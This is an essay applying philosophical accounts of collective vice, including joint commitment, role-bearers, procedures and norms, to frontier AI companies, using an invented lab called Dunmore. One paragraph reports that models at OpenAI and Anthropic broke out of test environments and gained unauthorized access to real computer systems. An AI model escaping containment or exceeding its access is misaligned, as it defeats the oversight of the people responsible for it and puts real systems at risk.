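# Institutional vice and collective character in AI companies

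## What it means to call an AI company reckless or arrogant

An institutional vice is a lasting fault in an organization's character, such as the greed of a casino or the dishonesty of a tobacco firm. Philosophers have studied such faults closely only in the last two decades or so, as part of an older debate about whether groups can act, hold beliefs and bear responsibility. Critics and departing employees now call the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence reckless, careless or arrogant. These words come from the way people judge one another, and it is not obvious what would make them true of a company.

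In October 2026, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He also said that the company takes less care than he thinks it needs to. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it has to slow down, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). If Robinson is right about both the people and the company, OpenAI lacks a kind of care that its employees seem to have as individuals.

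### A lasting disposition

Philosophers usually define vice by analogy with virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in characteristic ways, which distinguishes it from a mere habit such as drinking tea. A vice is a lasting disposition to act, feel or think badly, for which its bearer deserves blame or at least criticism. Incapacity alone does not meet this last condition, so a start-up with four employees may be poor at spotting dangers without being careless.

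A vice is a tendency to act badly, so a single bad act is not a vice. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These escapes point to a vice in either company only if it tends to let such things happen. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, which is some evidence that they don't.

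A vice also does not require a bad outcome. As Baddorf and McKay (2024) point out in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, most careless drivers do not crash on any given trip. When they do, they might have avoided the crash on a different road, but they would still have been careless. A vice also differs from a policy, which is a decision that a board can reverse in an afternoon. A company may adopt a bad policy through an honest mistake and drop it once it learns better, or it may keep an excellent policy on paper and routinely ignore it.

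Baddorf and McKay ask only that the disposition be "reasonably" stable over time and reasonably broad, so that it shows itself across a range of similar situations. They add that almost all sides in the philosophical debate over individual virtue think people's dispositions are often less broad or stable than we tend to assume, so the dispositions of organizations may not need to be as broad or stable as we might expect either. In OpenAI's case, there is at least a hint of stability over time. Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Two complaints of the same kind, more than two years apart, are what one would expect if the trait is real, but they are thin evidence because people who resign in protest are hardly a random sample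 of the staff.

### The bearer of the trait

A group can have a lasting trait only if the group itself lasts. Baddorf and McKay limit their theory to "collectives", which are organized, structured groups that can survive losing at least some members and can typically pursue goals that not every member shares. BP and the French government qualify, and an informal chess club might, but two people walking to the shop together do not. *Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice* (2022) gives a functionalist analysis, on which a group is an agent to the extent that it is a system that functions as one. A company does much of this through decision procedures such as board votes, launch reviews and lines of reporting. The AI industry as a whole has no such procedures, so someone who calls it arrogant must mean something looser, perhaps that most of the companies in it are arrogant.

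Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write, program, do research and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American examples. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021 and have long presented it as the more safety-minded of the two. Huamani reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Google's AI work already belonged to a listed company.

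People inside these companies describe the danger more openly than people at most firms accused of recklessness or arrogance. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger personally puts the chance of this above 10% within a decade. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" and did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

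### Bad motives or bad effects

Philosophers disagree about what makes a disposition a vice. Some look to its effects. Julia Driver holds that vices are traits that systematically produce more bad than good in the actual world. Quassim Cassam applies a similar test to epistemic vices, the vices of thinking and inquiry, which he says obstruct the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge. Dolin (2025) describes both positions in *Against obstructivism*, which argues against Cassam's. Other philosophers look to motives. Tanesini (2018), in *Epistemic Vice and Motivation*, argues that every vice of intellectual character includes a motive to avoid or oppose something that is good in itself for a thinker, such as the labour of inquiry or other people's intellectual achievements.

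The two views can judge the same company differently. A lab might dismiss most of the faults that outside researchers report to it, and so keep releasing models with those faults. On the effects view, this lab has an epistemic vice, whatever its managers' motives. On the motive view, the lab is mistaken if its managers honestly but wrongly believe that their own tests are better, and vicious if they cannot bear to learn from outsiders. If a regulator forced a lab with this second motive to fix every reported fault, its conduct would no longer do much harm. The effects view would then give little reason to criticize it, while on the motive view its character would be as bad as before.

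Dolin's objections to the effects view carry over to companies fairly well. He describes people who grew up under domineering know-it-alls and now, trying to be humble, give up sound beliefs at the first challenge. Their trait obstructs knowledge, yet few of us would call it a vice. A lab whose founders had fled an overbearing employer might defer to every critic in the same way. He also argues that a trait can deserve criticism without obstructing knowledge. For example, someone who fumes while waiting for news that they can't speed up doesn't lose any knowledge by fuming.

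The motive view has a different weakness. Tanesini discusses Charlie Crerar's counterexample of Oblomov, the hero of Goncharov's novel. Oblomov lies on a sofa because nothing seems worth the effort, and his fault looks like the absence of a good motive. Tanesini replies that laziness involves a bad motive, a real aversion to effort. Many complaints about companies describe something similar, where nobody opposes safety but the safety work does not get done. To call that a vice, a defender of the motive view has to find an aversion behind the neglect, perhaps to delay or expense.

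Luck complicates the effects view further. A company that runs a one-in-ten risk of disaster every year has a 59% chance of avoiding disaster for five years. Driver can still count its recklessness as a vice, because she judges a trait by its effects across many cases, and a few lucky ones do not change that judgment. But only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, so the evidence has to come largely from reckless organizations in other industries.

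In *Corporate Vice*, Collins ties a company's vices to the human good that its kind of business serves, such as financial security for a bank, knowledge for a school, or play for a casino. A casino becomes vicious when it fosters addiction. Collins argues that a company's self-chosen purpose cannot be the standard, because it would be circular for a company to look to its own purposes for guidance. AI companies often cite their missions, but a critic following Collins would ask what good general-purpose AI serves, and would not accept the mission statement as the answer. Collins calls the proposal tentative, and it is hard to apply to a product with so many uses.

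### Reckless, careless, arrogant

"Reckless" and "arrogant" name different faults, though critics often use the words interchangeably. The examples below are invented, and each describes something a company does regularly.

| Trait | What it is | A company that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Going ahead despite awareness of a serious risk that the expected benefit does not justify | Its testers find that a model could help amateurs make a pathogen, and managers launch on schedule |
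| Negligence | Falling short of the care one owes to others, whether or not one notices the risk | It never tests for that ability, although its rivals do |
| Rashness | Deciding too fast to weigh the risk | It sets launch dates in one meeting, the day after a rival's launch |
| Carelessness | A standing lack of attention to what could go wrong | Engineers run risky tests without checking that the machines are offline |
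| Arrogance | Overrating one's own judgement and discounting correction | Managers treat outside testers' findings as an affront |
| Overconfidence | Being surer than the evidence allows | It puts the odds of a failure far too low, and revises them when someone shows the error |
| Closed-mindedness | Unwillingness to take seriously what conflicts with one's views | It will not reopen its choice of safety method, whoever raises the doubt |

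Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from carelessness, which is why the law treats recklessness as worse, though less bad than malice. After statements like Hubinger's, a frontier AI company can hardly claim that nobody there had noticed the danger. The serious charge against such a company is therefore usually recklessness, and the dispute is over the last part of the definition, whether the expected benefit justifies the risk. Coxon's own account, as Stanciuc summarizes it, is that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Someone who shares that belief may think going ahead is the smaller risk, and so not reckless. Two people can agree on every fact about a launch and still disagree about whether it was reckless, because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

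Arrogance is hard to tell from honest error. Tanesini contrasts two imaginary scientists who dismiss the same criticism, only one of whom is arrogant. "Copernicus" sincerely overrates his own ability and does not see that the criticism is a real challenge. The arrogant one, "Galileo", takes criticism as an insult to his standing and enjoys seeing others fail. Their refusals look much alike from outside, so an observer learns more from what a company does after someone has proved it wrong.

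Galileo's arrogance also makes him closed-minded, but closed-mindedness can come from self-doubt instead. Tanesini borrows James Montmarquet's example of a woman who stops listening to contrary views because she fears she is too gullible. A company that critics once misled might stop listening for the same reason, without thinking itself superior to anyone.

A chief executive's arrogance does not prove that the company is arrogant. Collins gives the example of Elon Musk and Tesla: if Musk is arrogant, that may be good evidence that Tesla is too, because he has so much influence over it, but one still has to examine Tesla to find out.

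### Three questions

Arguments about a company's character tend to mix up three questions: whether a company can have a vice of its own, whether this company has one, and whether saying so adds anything to a list of its bad policies.

Someone who defends OpenAI by saying that companies have no minds addresses only whether a company can be reckless or arrogant at all, and the same defence would clear every tobacco firm. Philosophers disagree on that question. Some hold the summative account, on which a group has a trait only if all, most or the leading members have it, while others allow that a group can have a trait its members lack. Broken promises and escaped models are evidence about a particular company, but such evidence is hard to complete. As Collins says, companies make themselves look better than they are, and an outsider often needs deep inside knowledge to judge what they are really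 like. That is one reason the testimony of people who leave carries weight, despite its bias.

Attributing character to a company might not be useful even if the answers to the other two questions were yes. Sean Cordell suggests talking about desirable structural features instead of group virtues. By the same reasoning, a critic could list an AI company's short testing periods and weak review board without mentioning its character.

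Baddorf and McKay reply, first, that the vocabulary of virtue and vice allows for disdain and admiration. These attitudes suit anything that can have a good or bad character, and people do not disdain a structural feature by itself. They concede that companies are not appropriate targets for at least one kind of moral blame. Their argument also depends on whether a company can have a character, since disdain for a company makes sense only if it has one.

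They also argue that learning that their organization is vicious moves people more than learning that it has a feature with bad effects, and they describe a "natural horror" at finding oneself part of an evil group. They cite research by Chun on virtue rather than vice, which found that employees identify more readily with an employer they see as virtuous. Coxon's decision to leave the AI industry altogether fits the claim about vice. But a false accusation of vice could move people just as strongly, so this is as much a reason to use the word carefully as a reason to use it.

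Baddorf and McKay's last argument seems the most useful to anyone trying to change a company. Many combinations of rules and people can produce the same trait, so they advise a group to start with the character it wants and then look for the rules and people that would produce it. A lab that wants to be open to correction might need an outside audit, a different bonus scheme or a new head of research, and it couldn't work out which from a list of its current bad policies.

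A disposition, unlike a list of past conduct, can also help explain why a company acted as it did. Hurka (2020) notes in *Virtues and vices* that character traits can play this role in explanations. What explains past conduct can also help predict future conduct. If a company is careless, replacing one lax policy will probably leave it lax about something that no policy covers yet. Hurka also reports the standard challenge from social psychologists who think that seemingly trivial features of a situation explain more of our behaviour than character does. An AI company's situation includes a race against well-funded rivals, which is far from trivial, so a critic who accuses the company of vice has to show that some of its conduct comes from the company itself.

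## Accounts that locate a company's vice in its members

The most direct way to show that a company's bad conduct comes from the company itself is to find the fault in the people who run it and work for it. Philosophers have developed several accounts of collective vice that take this approach. The simplest is a count of how many members have the fault, and the most developed explains what people take on when they act as a group. An invented case shows where these accounts differ.

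Dunmore is an AI company with 600 employees. All of them, including the directors, would tell a friend that no lab should release a model before its testers have finished. Yet Dunmore released its last five models before testing was complete, and a critic calls the company reckless. At each launch meeting, people kept their doubts to themselves because they expected their colleagues to find an objection tiresome.

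### Adding up the members

On the summative account, "The jury is fair-minded" just means that enough of the jurors are. Part of the account's appeal, as Baddorf and McKay explain, is that people have virtues and vices partly because they have minds, and it can sound absurd to say that a group has a mind beyond those of its members. The account also plainly works for some groups. Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, gives the example of people who choose Swedish cars. If they are safety-conscious as a group, that is only because enough of them are individually.

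How many members must have the trait is less clear. If all of them must, a company of thousands does not count as careless if one bookkeeper is careful. If a majority is enough, a company's character may depend on people who have no say in what it does. Counting only the directors avoids both problems, but Collins objects that the traits of people lower down may determine much of a company's behaviour. At an AI lab, the engineer who decides how long a test runs may matter more than a director who reads a summary of the result.

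A summativist also has to decide who the members are. Shareholders and outside agents are both candidates. Collins warns against using the company's own organization chart to decide, since a company could then disown an awkward person's traits by leaving that person off it. The right answer may differ between companies. In a firm with a democratic culture, it seems natural to count everyone equally. But finding out whether a firm has a democratic culture requires studying the firm as well as its members, and much of the appeal of counting was that it avoided such study.

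Many offences require a state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, and English courts long looked for a company's state of mind generally only in its directors. In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a company was generally guilty of such an offence only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will", normally a board member, had the required state of mind. In a later case against Barclays, courts read this so narrowly that even a managing director and a finance director acting together might not qualify if they had no authority to do what they did. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) reports that critics thought the rule unfair because it made small businesses easier to convict than large ones, whose senior managers are often further from the crime.

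Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now makes a company liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. It took effect on 29 June, according to Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026). Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a "senior manager" is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the organization, so the term may cover people far below the board.

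The law attributes single offences, not lasting traits, to companies, so it can't establish whose character makes a company reckless. But it suggests that a directors-only rule is too lenient on large organizations. The Law Commission also concluded that it should be possible to convict a company of collective negligence when no individual was negligent, for instance because nobody had been given the necessary responsibility. No version of the summative account allows a company to be negligent when none of its members is.

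On these accounts, Dunmore is a cautious company whether we count all its employees, most of them or only the directors, since they all favour caution. This is hard to reconcile with its five early launches. De Ridder (2022), in *Three models for collective intellectual virtues*, gives some reasons why good members may fail to make a good group. Too much of a good trait can become a fault, as when a group of open-minded people becomes credulous. Different virtues can weaken each other, as when a creative person works with a meticulous one. The organization's culture can also stop people from using their virtues, which is close to what happens at Dunmore's meetings.

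The summative reading has also caused confusion outside philosophy. In 1999 the Macpherson report, on the London police's handling of the murder of the black teenager Stephen Lawrence, found institutional racism in the force. Fricker recounts that the head of the force had feared such a finding because people would take it to mean that most officers had racism in their minds as they worked. The report carefully distinguished racist outcomes from the attitudes of individual officers. Critics of AI companies face the same problem. An engineer who hears her company called reckless may take it as a remark about her and reply that she and her colleagues are careful.

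### People in their roles

In *Collective Epistemic Virtues* (2007), Reza Lahroodi argues that accounts based on individuals are either too weak or too strong, and he gives one of the best-known counterexamples to them. As Fricker retells the example, the members of an administrative church committee are each open-minded about gay rights, but they show a certain closed-mindedness when they meet as a committee. Perhaps each wants the others to think they are following the church's line, or they fear how powerful people outside the committee would react. The committee is closed-minded even though each member is individually open-minded. Lahroodi also imagines two committees that have the same members but differ in character because they have different remits. They could not differ if a committee's traits were the sum of its members' general traits.

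Fricker thinks the church committee example refutes only the simplest kind of summativism. A more careful summativist can count how people behave in the meeting instead of how they behave in general. The committee's closed-mindedness is then the sum of the closed-mindedness each member shows there, even if it is out of character. The same goes for a football team whose mild-mannered players become fiercely competitive on the pitch.

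This reply gives an odd result for Dunmore. Its employees are mostly timid at launch meetings, so on this view the company is timid, but the critic accused it of recklessness. The summativist might answer that anyone who sees a serious risk and helps to take it anyway is reckless, whatever their reason for staying quiet. That is plausible for the managers who approve the launch, but less so for a junior engineer who says nothing.

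Fricker's own counterexample is harder for a summativist to explain. She imagines the committee of a local amateur dramatics society, which takes over the town hall every Thursday evening and fills all the parking spaces. As residents, the committee members find this a nuisance and would not be sorry if the society closed, but as committee members they work wholeheartedly for its survival, and they all know which attitude to bring to a meeting. Unlike the people on the church committee, who give way to social pressure, they are obliged by their position to care about the society, and it makes no sense to describe their devotion without mentioning the committee. A summativist who wants to count devoted individuals will find them only when the members are acting in their committee role.

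Fricker calls these hats "practical identities", a term she takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Kaeslin (2024), in *Virtuous Collective Attention*, gives the example of a cyclist who is also a regular at a café beside a bike route. As a cyclist she wants the café's customers to stay out of the way, and as a customer she wants cyclists to look out for her. Korsgaard thinks a person should try to reconcile such conflicts, but on Fricker's use of the term they are harmless. Kaeslin goes further than Fricker and argues that a group is made up of practical identities rather than individuals. On this view, an academic department can keep its commitment to thorough research while its professors and students come and go. An AI company with high staff turnover could keep a bad commitment in the same way.

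Collins draws the same distinction between two views of corporate vice. On the first, a company's vices are the traits of individuals, considered apart from the company, while on the second they are traits that people have as role-bearers, within and because of their positions. Collins argues that the first view must be wrong, using dishonesty as an example. Everyone in a company might be scrupulously honest at home and lie at work. Or they might all be liars and cheats at home, but work in a company set up so that nobody can do either on the job.

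The role-bearer view explains Dunmore better. On this view, what matters is how employees are disposed to act at work, where they let half-tested models go out, and not what they say over dinner. Dunmore is reckless if enough of its employees, or enough of the important ones, are ready to run serious risks when they act for the company.

### Joint commitment

The role-bearer view needs to explain how people can have a motive as members that they lack as private persons. Fricker takes her explanation from Margaret Gilbert's work on joint commitment. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, Gilbert (2011) describes Beth and Mary, who are out on a walk together. If Mary starts to draw ahead, Beth has the standing to rebuke her and demand that she slow down, simply because they are walking together. Having this standing does not mean that Beth ought to use it, since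 Mary might be so sensitive that a rebuke would make her ill. Mary would also be at fault if she went off on her own without Beth's agreement.

Gilbert doubts that two matching personal intentions could explain this, because each of us can drop a personal intention at will. She attributes it to a joint commitment between Beth and Mary. People make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know that everyone has done so. None of them can then cancel the commitment alone. They don't need to make an explicit agreement, and the commitment can form gradually among people who have never met.

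For Gilbert, a joint commitment is a commitment to do something "as a body", where doing includes believing and feeling. To believe as a body that a model is safe, people must speak and act together, as far as they can, as a single believer would, but none of them has to believe it personally. Andersen (2017) points out that, on this account, each member owes it to the others not to express contrary beliefs, and the others may rebuke anyone who does.

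Fricker builds on this to give two conditions for collective virtue. First, the members must jointly commit to a good motive, which means committing to pursue a good end because it is good. Her example is a research team whose members commit to being thorough and agree to run their experiments one more time. Each of them now has the motive as a member of the team, whatever they feel privately, and if one of them moves on without repeating the experiments, the others can demand an explanation. Second, the team must reliably do thorough work over a suitable period and range of situations. If it meets both conditions, the team itself is thorough. For collective vice, Fricker replaces the good motive with a bad one, as when a team commits to presenting its findings as proven even if that requires falsifying the evidence.

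Some virtues depend more on skill than on motive, and Fricker adjusts the account for them. In Fricker's example, four soldiers on night watch each look in a different direction. They may have no noble motives, but they jointly commit to keeping watch by a good method and reliably spot what they should, so the watch is vigilant. The next night's soldiers play cards, tell jokes and doze off. They never jointly commit to vigilance, and Fricker concludes that their watch is negligent. A group can therefore be negligent without committing to anything bad, if it lacks a commitment it ought to have.

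Gilbert's joint commitment seems to need everyone's participation, which might make it too strict for an account meant to allow for groups whose members mostly lack the trait. Fricker answers that people can take part as "passengers", who go along with a motive they do not personally have. On an appointments committee, a few members may care about equal opportunities while the others follow their lead. Even if all the members are passengers following procedures set from above, the committee has the virtue as long as it reliably gives candidates an equal chance.

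Lahroodi raised a different worry, that the parties to a joint commitment must know about it, while people often have virtues and vices without realizing it. Fricker replies that the members must know what they have committed to, but need not know that it is a virtue or a vice, or how reliably they live up to it. For example, a product team may agree to always ship on time without realizing that this makes it careless.

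Kaeslin objects that Fricker requires a group to be reliable without explaining how it becomes reliable. This is a real gap, because the passengers, at least, have no strong motive of their own to continue when the work gets tedious. Kaeslin proposes turning commitments into policies, procedures and rules, which can keep a group acting on those commitments whatever its members want that day.

To apply this to Dunmore, we need to know what its employees have jointly committed to. One test is how colleagues respond when an employee asks for two more weeks of testing. Suppose they remind her that "we agreed on May", and she accepts that they have a right to complain. This suggests a joint commitment to the launch date. A launch date is not a bad motive, so this commitment does not give Dunmore the falsifying team's kind of vice. But Dunmore is negligent, like the soldiers who played cards, because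 its employees have never jointly committed to finishing the tests and reliably fail to finish them.

Recklessness is harder to establish, since it requires awareness of the risk. Gilbert explains what a group believes or knows by what its members are jointly committed to believing. Nobody voiced a doubt at Dunmore's launch meetings, so there may be no joint commitment to believe that the launches were dangerous, although each employee believes it. Dunmore as a group would then be unaware of a danger that all 600 employees see. It could still be to blame, because Gilbert requires only that a group should have known better, but the charge would shift from recklessness towards negligence. This result is awkward for the theory, because the silence that makes Dunmore dangerous would also protect it from the more serious charge. A defender could perhaps reply that Dunmore learned of the danger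 when a manager with authority to act for it accepted a report that the tests were incomplete.

### Prejudices that cancel out

Some groups have traits that come neither from the sum of their members' traits nor from a joint commitment. Fricker imagines a debating society whose members are all thoroughly prejudiced, but in opposite directions and in equal measure, so that their debates are neutral overall. This is another counterexample to the summative account, because nobody in the society is neutral. But Fricker denies that such a group has a virtue. She gives the example of a similar jury, which reaches a fair verdict although no juror makes a fair-minded contribution. Virtuous agents deserve credit because they act well out of a good motive or skill. The jury's verdict is fair only because the jurors' prejudices happened to balance, not because of any sensitivity to what fairness demands.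 Fricker says that such groups have only "shadow versions" of virtues, and that the same holds for vices.

Baddorf and McKay accept that a group earns no credit for a lucky result, but they point out that a balance of biases need not be luck. A legal system might reliably put together juries whose members' biases cancel out, and they suspect that jury selection in the United States may be designed to do something like this. If half the population leans each way, a jury of 12 picked at random splits six and six only about 23% of the time. A rule that six jurors must come from each side produces that split every time. The individual jurors are no fairer under the rule, so their characters don't deserve credit for the improvement.

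Baddorf and McKay are unsure whether the virtue would belong to the jury or to the legal system. A jury may not exist in enough different circumstances to have a broad disposition, since replacing one juror might make it a different jury. This is less of a problem for companies, because they outlast changes of staff.

Some research also suggests that individual faults can reliably benefit a group. De Ridder describes Paul Smart's argument that groups working on a hard problem can do better when members trust each other less or cling to their own ideas, because a group that shares information too easily settles too early on a mediocre answer. An AI company might apply this by giving an over-eager product team and an over-suspicious safety team equal power over launches. If the resulting decisions were sound year after year, it would seem grudging to deny that the company's caution was real.

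Fricker could still insist that someone in the company must aim at caution, but this is hard to square with her own night watch example, where she says the soldiers' motives do not matter as long as they perform. The soldiers differ from the jurors in having jointly committed to keeping watch. It is not obvious why a group's reliable success should count when it rests on a commitment but not when it rests on how someone chose and combined the members.

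### Large companies and mixed faults

Collins doubts that joint commitments are common enough to explain corporate vice. In a large corporation, it is very rare for enough members to share any joint commitment, let alone one to display some trait as a body. Many workers feel little connection to their employer or to each other. If vices had to come from joint commitments, implausibly few companies would be vicious.

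Gilbert's account can partly answer this objection. She allows a group to make a joint commitment that authorizes a leader to make further ones on its behalf. In her example, a large group accepts that a man called Rex will set its goals, and the group may then do something horrible in pursuit of a goal that some members have never heard of. A company seems similar, with its chief executive in Rex's role. However, an employee who follows instructions for a salary has not obviously committed herself to her colleagues. She can also resign without asking them, whereas leaving one of Gilbert's joint commitments usually requires the other members' consent, though Gilbert allows that they may give it in advance. The objection probably applies less to a young AI company whose staff joined for its mission than to a supermarket chain.

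Baddorf and McKay describe a company in which the commitment seems to be missing altogether. Most or all of its employees do not care about the environment, but they carefully follow a policy of checking for environmental problems and correcting them. Baddorf and McKay call the company environmentally virtuous, although its employees have never jointly committed to caring. Fricker could call the employees passengers, like the members of the appointments committee who go along with procedures from above. That may save her account, but the policy would then explain most of the company's good conduct and the commitment would explain very little.

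Collins's other objection applies to any view that requires role-bearers to have the company's vice. Suppose one person in a company is forgetful at work, another is miserly and a third is selfish. With the wrong procedures, the company can still be callous. Collins gives no further details, but the company could be an insurer. A clerk mislays letters from sick customers, an accountant grudges every payment, and a manager attends only to cases that affect her bonus. For years, nobody responds to the customers' suffering, though none of the three is callous. Collins adds that even if one of them were callous, her callousness would not be the same thing as the company's, because a different mixture of faults could have produced the same trait in the company.

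The insurer is the reverse of the balanced jury, but in both cases the traits of individuals combine into a trait that none of them has. Fricker would therefore presumably call the insurer's callousness a shadow vice and withhold the usual blame. Baddorf and McKay's reply also applies here. If the insurer keeps hiring, paying and organizing people in ways that produce the same mixture, its callousness is no accident. Their view seems better, since a customer who has waited two years for an answer has encountered a settled feature of the company rather than bad luck.

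Collins denies that a company can have a vice only if its role-bearers do, but the role-bearer view is still useful. Collins thinks a company will often have a trait when enough of its role-bearers are firmly disposed to show it at work, especially if the company is closely held. The view also allows for degrees, so a company can be partly generous and partly miserly. And because people notice things and have feelings while they do their jobs, the view helps explain how a company could have the emotional side of a vice.

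Dunmore's launches might arise in the same way as the insurer's callousness. Perhaps its testers are slow to report, its product manager is an optimist, its finance chief is too thrifty to hire more testers, and its directors are too trusting to ask questions. None of them is reckless even at work, so on the role-bearer view Dunmore isn't either. Collins would leave open whether Dunmore is reckless, because she thinks a company's character also lies in its structure, procedures and culture. Fricker agrees that these matter a great deal, but she will not call them vicious by themselves. Her example is a child protection service with no procedure for handing over the cases of a social worker who falls ill. She thinks such a structure is not literally negligent by itself, because it has no will and only people can put it into practice, though it is natural to call it negligent.

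## Accounts that locate a company's vice in its structure, procedures and culture

Fricker will not call a badly designed child protection service negligent, because a structure has no will of its own. Collins thinks a structure can still be vicious. She takes a broadly functionalist approach to groups, on which "agency is as agency does", so a company's vices depend on how it functions over time and in different circumstances. How it functions depends on its structure, procedures, ethos and emotions. Collins argues that all four exist at the level of the company, and that at least the first three can be vicious even when nobody who works there is.

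### Structure and procedures

A company's structure determines how its roles relate to one another and to outsiders, mainly through lines of reporting and delegation. Collins compares it to a recipe for combining people into a company. The structure persists through minor changes to it and through changes of personnel, even of the chief executive, so it has the permanence that a vice needs. On Collins's view, a structure can be vicious by hindering transparency and accountability or by promoting corruption.

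Suppose that at Dunmore, the invented AI company whose cautious employees keep releasing half-tested models, the head of testing reports to the head of product, whose bonus depends on shipping on time. Bad test results then reach the directors only through the person with the most reason to soften them. A scrupulous head of product might pass them on in full, but every successor would face the same pressure, so accurate reporting would depend on who held the job.

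Procedures are the methods by which a company forms its equivalents of beliefs, preferences and intentions. They include voting rules, bargaining, debate, consultation and command, and they can be unwritten. Collins lists authoritarianism, managerialism and officiousness as vices that procedures can have despite the best efforts of the people who carry them out. For example, an officious procedure may require a kind clerk to ask a bereaved customer for the same form three times, even though the clerk hates doing it, because the payment system cannot release the money without it.

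### Three reviewers and a launch

A vote can produce a result that most of the voters reject. Suppose three reviewers make Dunmore's launch decisions. They must decide whether the tests were valid and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and company policy allows a launch only if both answers are yes.

| Reviewer | Were the tests valid? | Is the risk acceptable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
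| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and Dunmore launches, but if they vote directly on the launch, it fails by two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by shared reasoning does not settle which vote a group should hold.

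With separate votes, Dunmore's decision follows from its stated reasons, but two of the three reviewers think it is wrong. A direct vote produces the decision those two want, but Dunmore would then be holding back a model although most of its panel considers the tests valid and most considers the risk acceptable. It could not give a reason for doing so that a majority of the panel endorsed.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) explains that Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge several logically connected propositions. It wants a method that works for any consistent judgments the members might have, treats all members alike, and settles each proposition purely by the members' judgments on that proposition, using the same rule for every proposition. List and Pettit proved that no such method always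 gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to let some of its positions differ from those of its members. De Rooij (2022) explains in *Group Character* that an organization can, in extreme cases, endorse a view that none of its members holds. Adding a third question to Dunmore's policy can produce such a case. If a launch requires a yes to all three questions and each reviewer says no to a different one, every question passes by two to one, and Dunmore launches although all three reviewers oppose it.

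How often the procedure has this effect matters, because one strange result is not a vice. Suppose the reviewers answer the original two questions independently and each of the four possible pairs of answers is equally likely. Separate votes then lead to a launch in 16 of the 64 possible cases, and a direct vote in only 10. In the other six, one reviewer approves and the other two object for different reasons, as in the table. Real reviewers do not answer at random, but if a launch requires a yes to both questions, separate votes can never produce fewer launches than a direct vote. Dunmore's procedure therefore favours launching, whoever sits on the panel. Calling this a vice would be harsh if nobody had noticed the effect, since the separate votes have a respectable rationale, but fairer if managers learned of it and kept the procedure because it sped things up.

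### Ethos and norms

A company's ethos is its settled motives, values and unwritten norms. Collins begins with Pamela Bucy, a legal scholar who looks for a company's ethos in its hierarchy, its goals and policies, how it has treated past offences, how it teaches and monitors compliance with the law, and how it pays people. Collins finds this list too top-down. It leaves out unspoken standards of success, habits of attention, and people's sense of what is possible and what they can say. For example, no policy at Dunmore forbids raising doubts at launch meetings, yet nobody raises them.

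Collins uses Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm to show that an ethos can be vicious when the people who share it are not. On this definition, a social norm is a rule of behaviour that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe that most people in their reference network follow it and that most of those people think one ought to. A person's reference network is roughly the people whose conduct matters to them in the situation. "Prefer" has the economist's sense here, so it covers whatever people will do, however unhappily.

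A team of engineers might all work until ten at night because each believes the others would think badly of anyone who left at six, even though they all wish they were at home. Perhaps nobody would mind if a colleague left early, and each engineer has inferred otherwise from seeing the others at their desks. The norm still exists, because the definition depends on what people believe about each other, whether or not they are right. Collins concludes that the norm has the relevant vice, which might be greed or ruthless ambition, but the reluctant engineers do not.

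It is odd to call a rule greedy, since a rule doesn't want anything. A more cautious claim is that the norm helps make the company greedy, because it leads engineers to work the hours that a greedy employer would demand. This claim requires some link between the norm and the company. For example, the company might promote the people who stay latest, or plan projects on the assumption that everyone will work until ten. Without such a link, the engineers might just be the victims of a shared misunderstanding.

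The silence at Dunmore's launch meetings has the same form. Each employee keeps quiet because the others do and because she thinks they expect it. If she is wrong about what they expect, an anonymous survey might end the silence within weeks. A norm that most people privately endorse would be harder to change. So a critic who finds a bad norm has some reason to ask what people privately think of it before concluding that it is a lasting part of the company's character.

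To explain how an ethos becomes lasting, De Rooij begins with an invented tobacco company whose dishonest executives have spent decades denying the risks of smoking. When this starts to hurt profits, they rename the company Honest Tobacco and jointly commit it to honesty for honesty's sake, although privately each is still thinking of the money. De Rooij argues that this would be too easy a way for a company to become honest. A virtue takes time and effort to acquire, and the executives could drop their commitment as quickly as they made it.

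On de Rooij's own account, an honest company must be organized so that honest motives reliably guide what it does, even when other motives conflict with them. To deserve deep praise or blame for a disposition like this, a company must also have developed it through its routines, the recurring patterns of activity, such as how it conducts sales, that work in an organization as habits do in a person. People adjust routines according to their results, so over the years an organization learns good or bad lessons from its experience. The energy trader Enron had thorough ethics codes, but its employees gradually broke more and more norms, until the company had an entrenched disposition to commit fraud.

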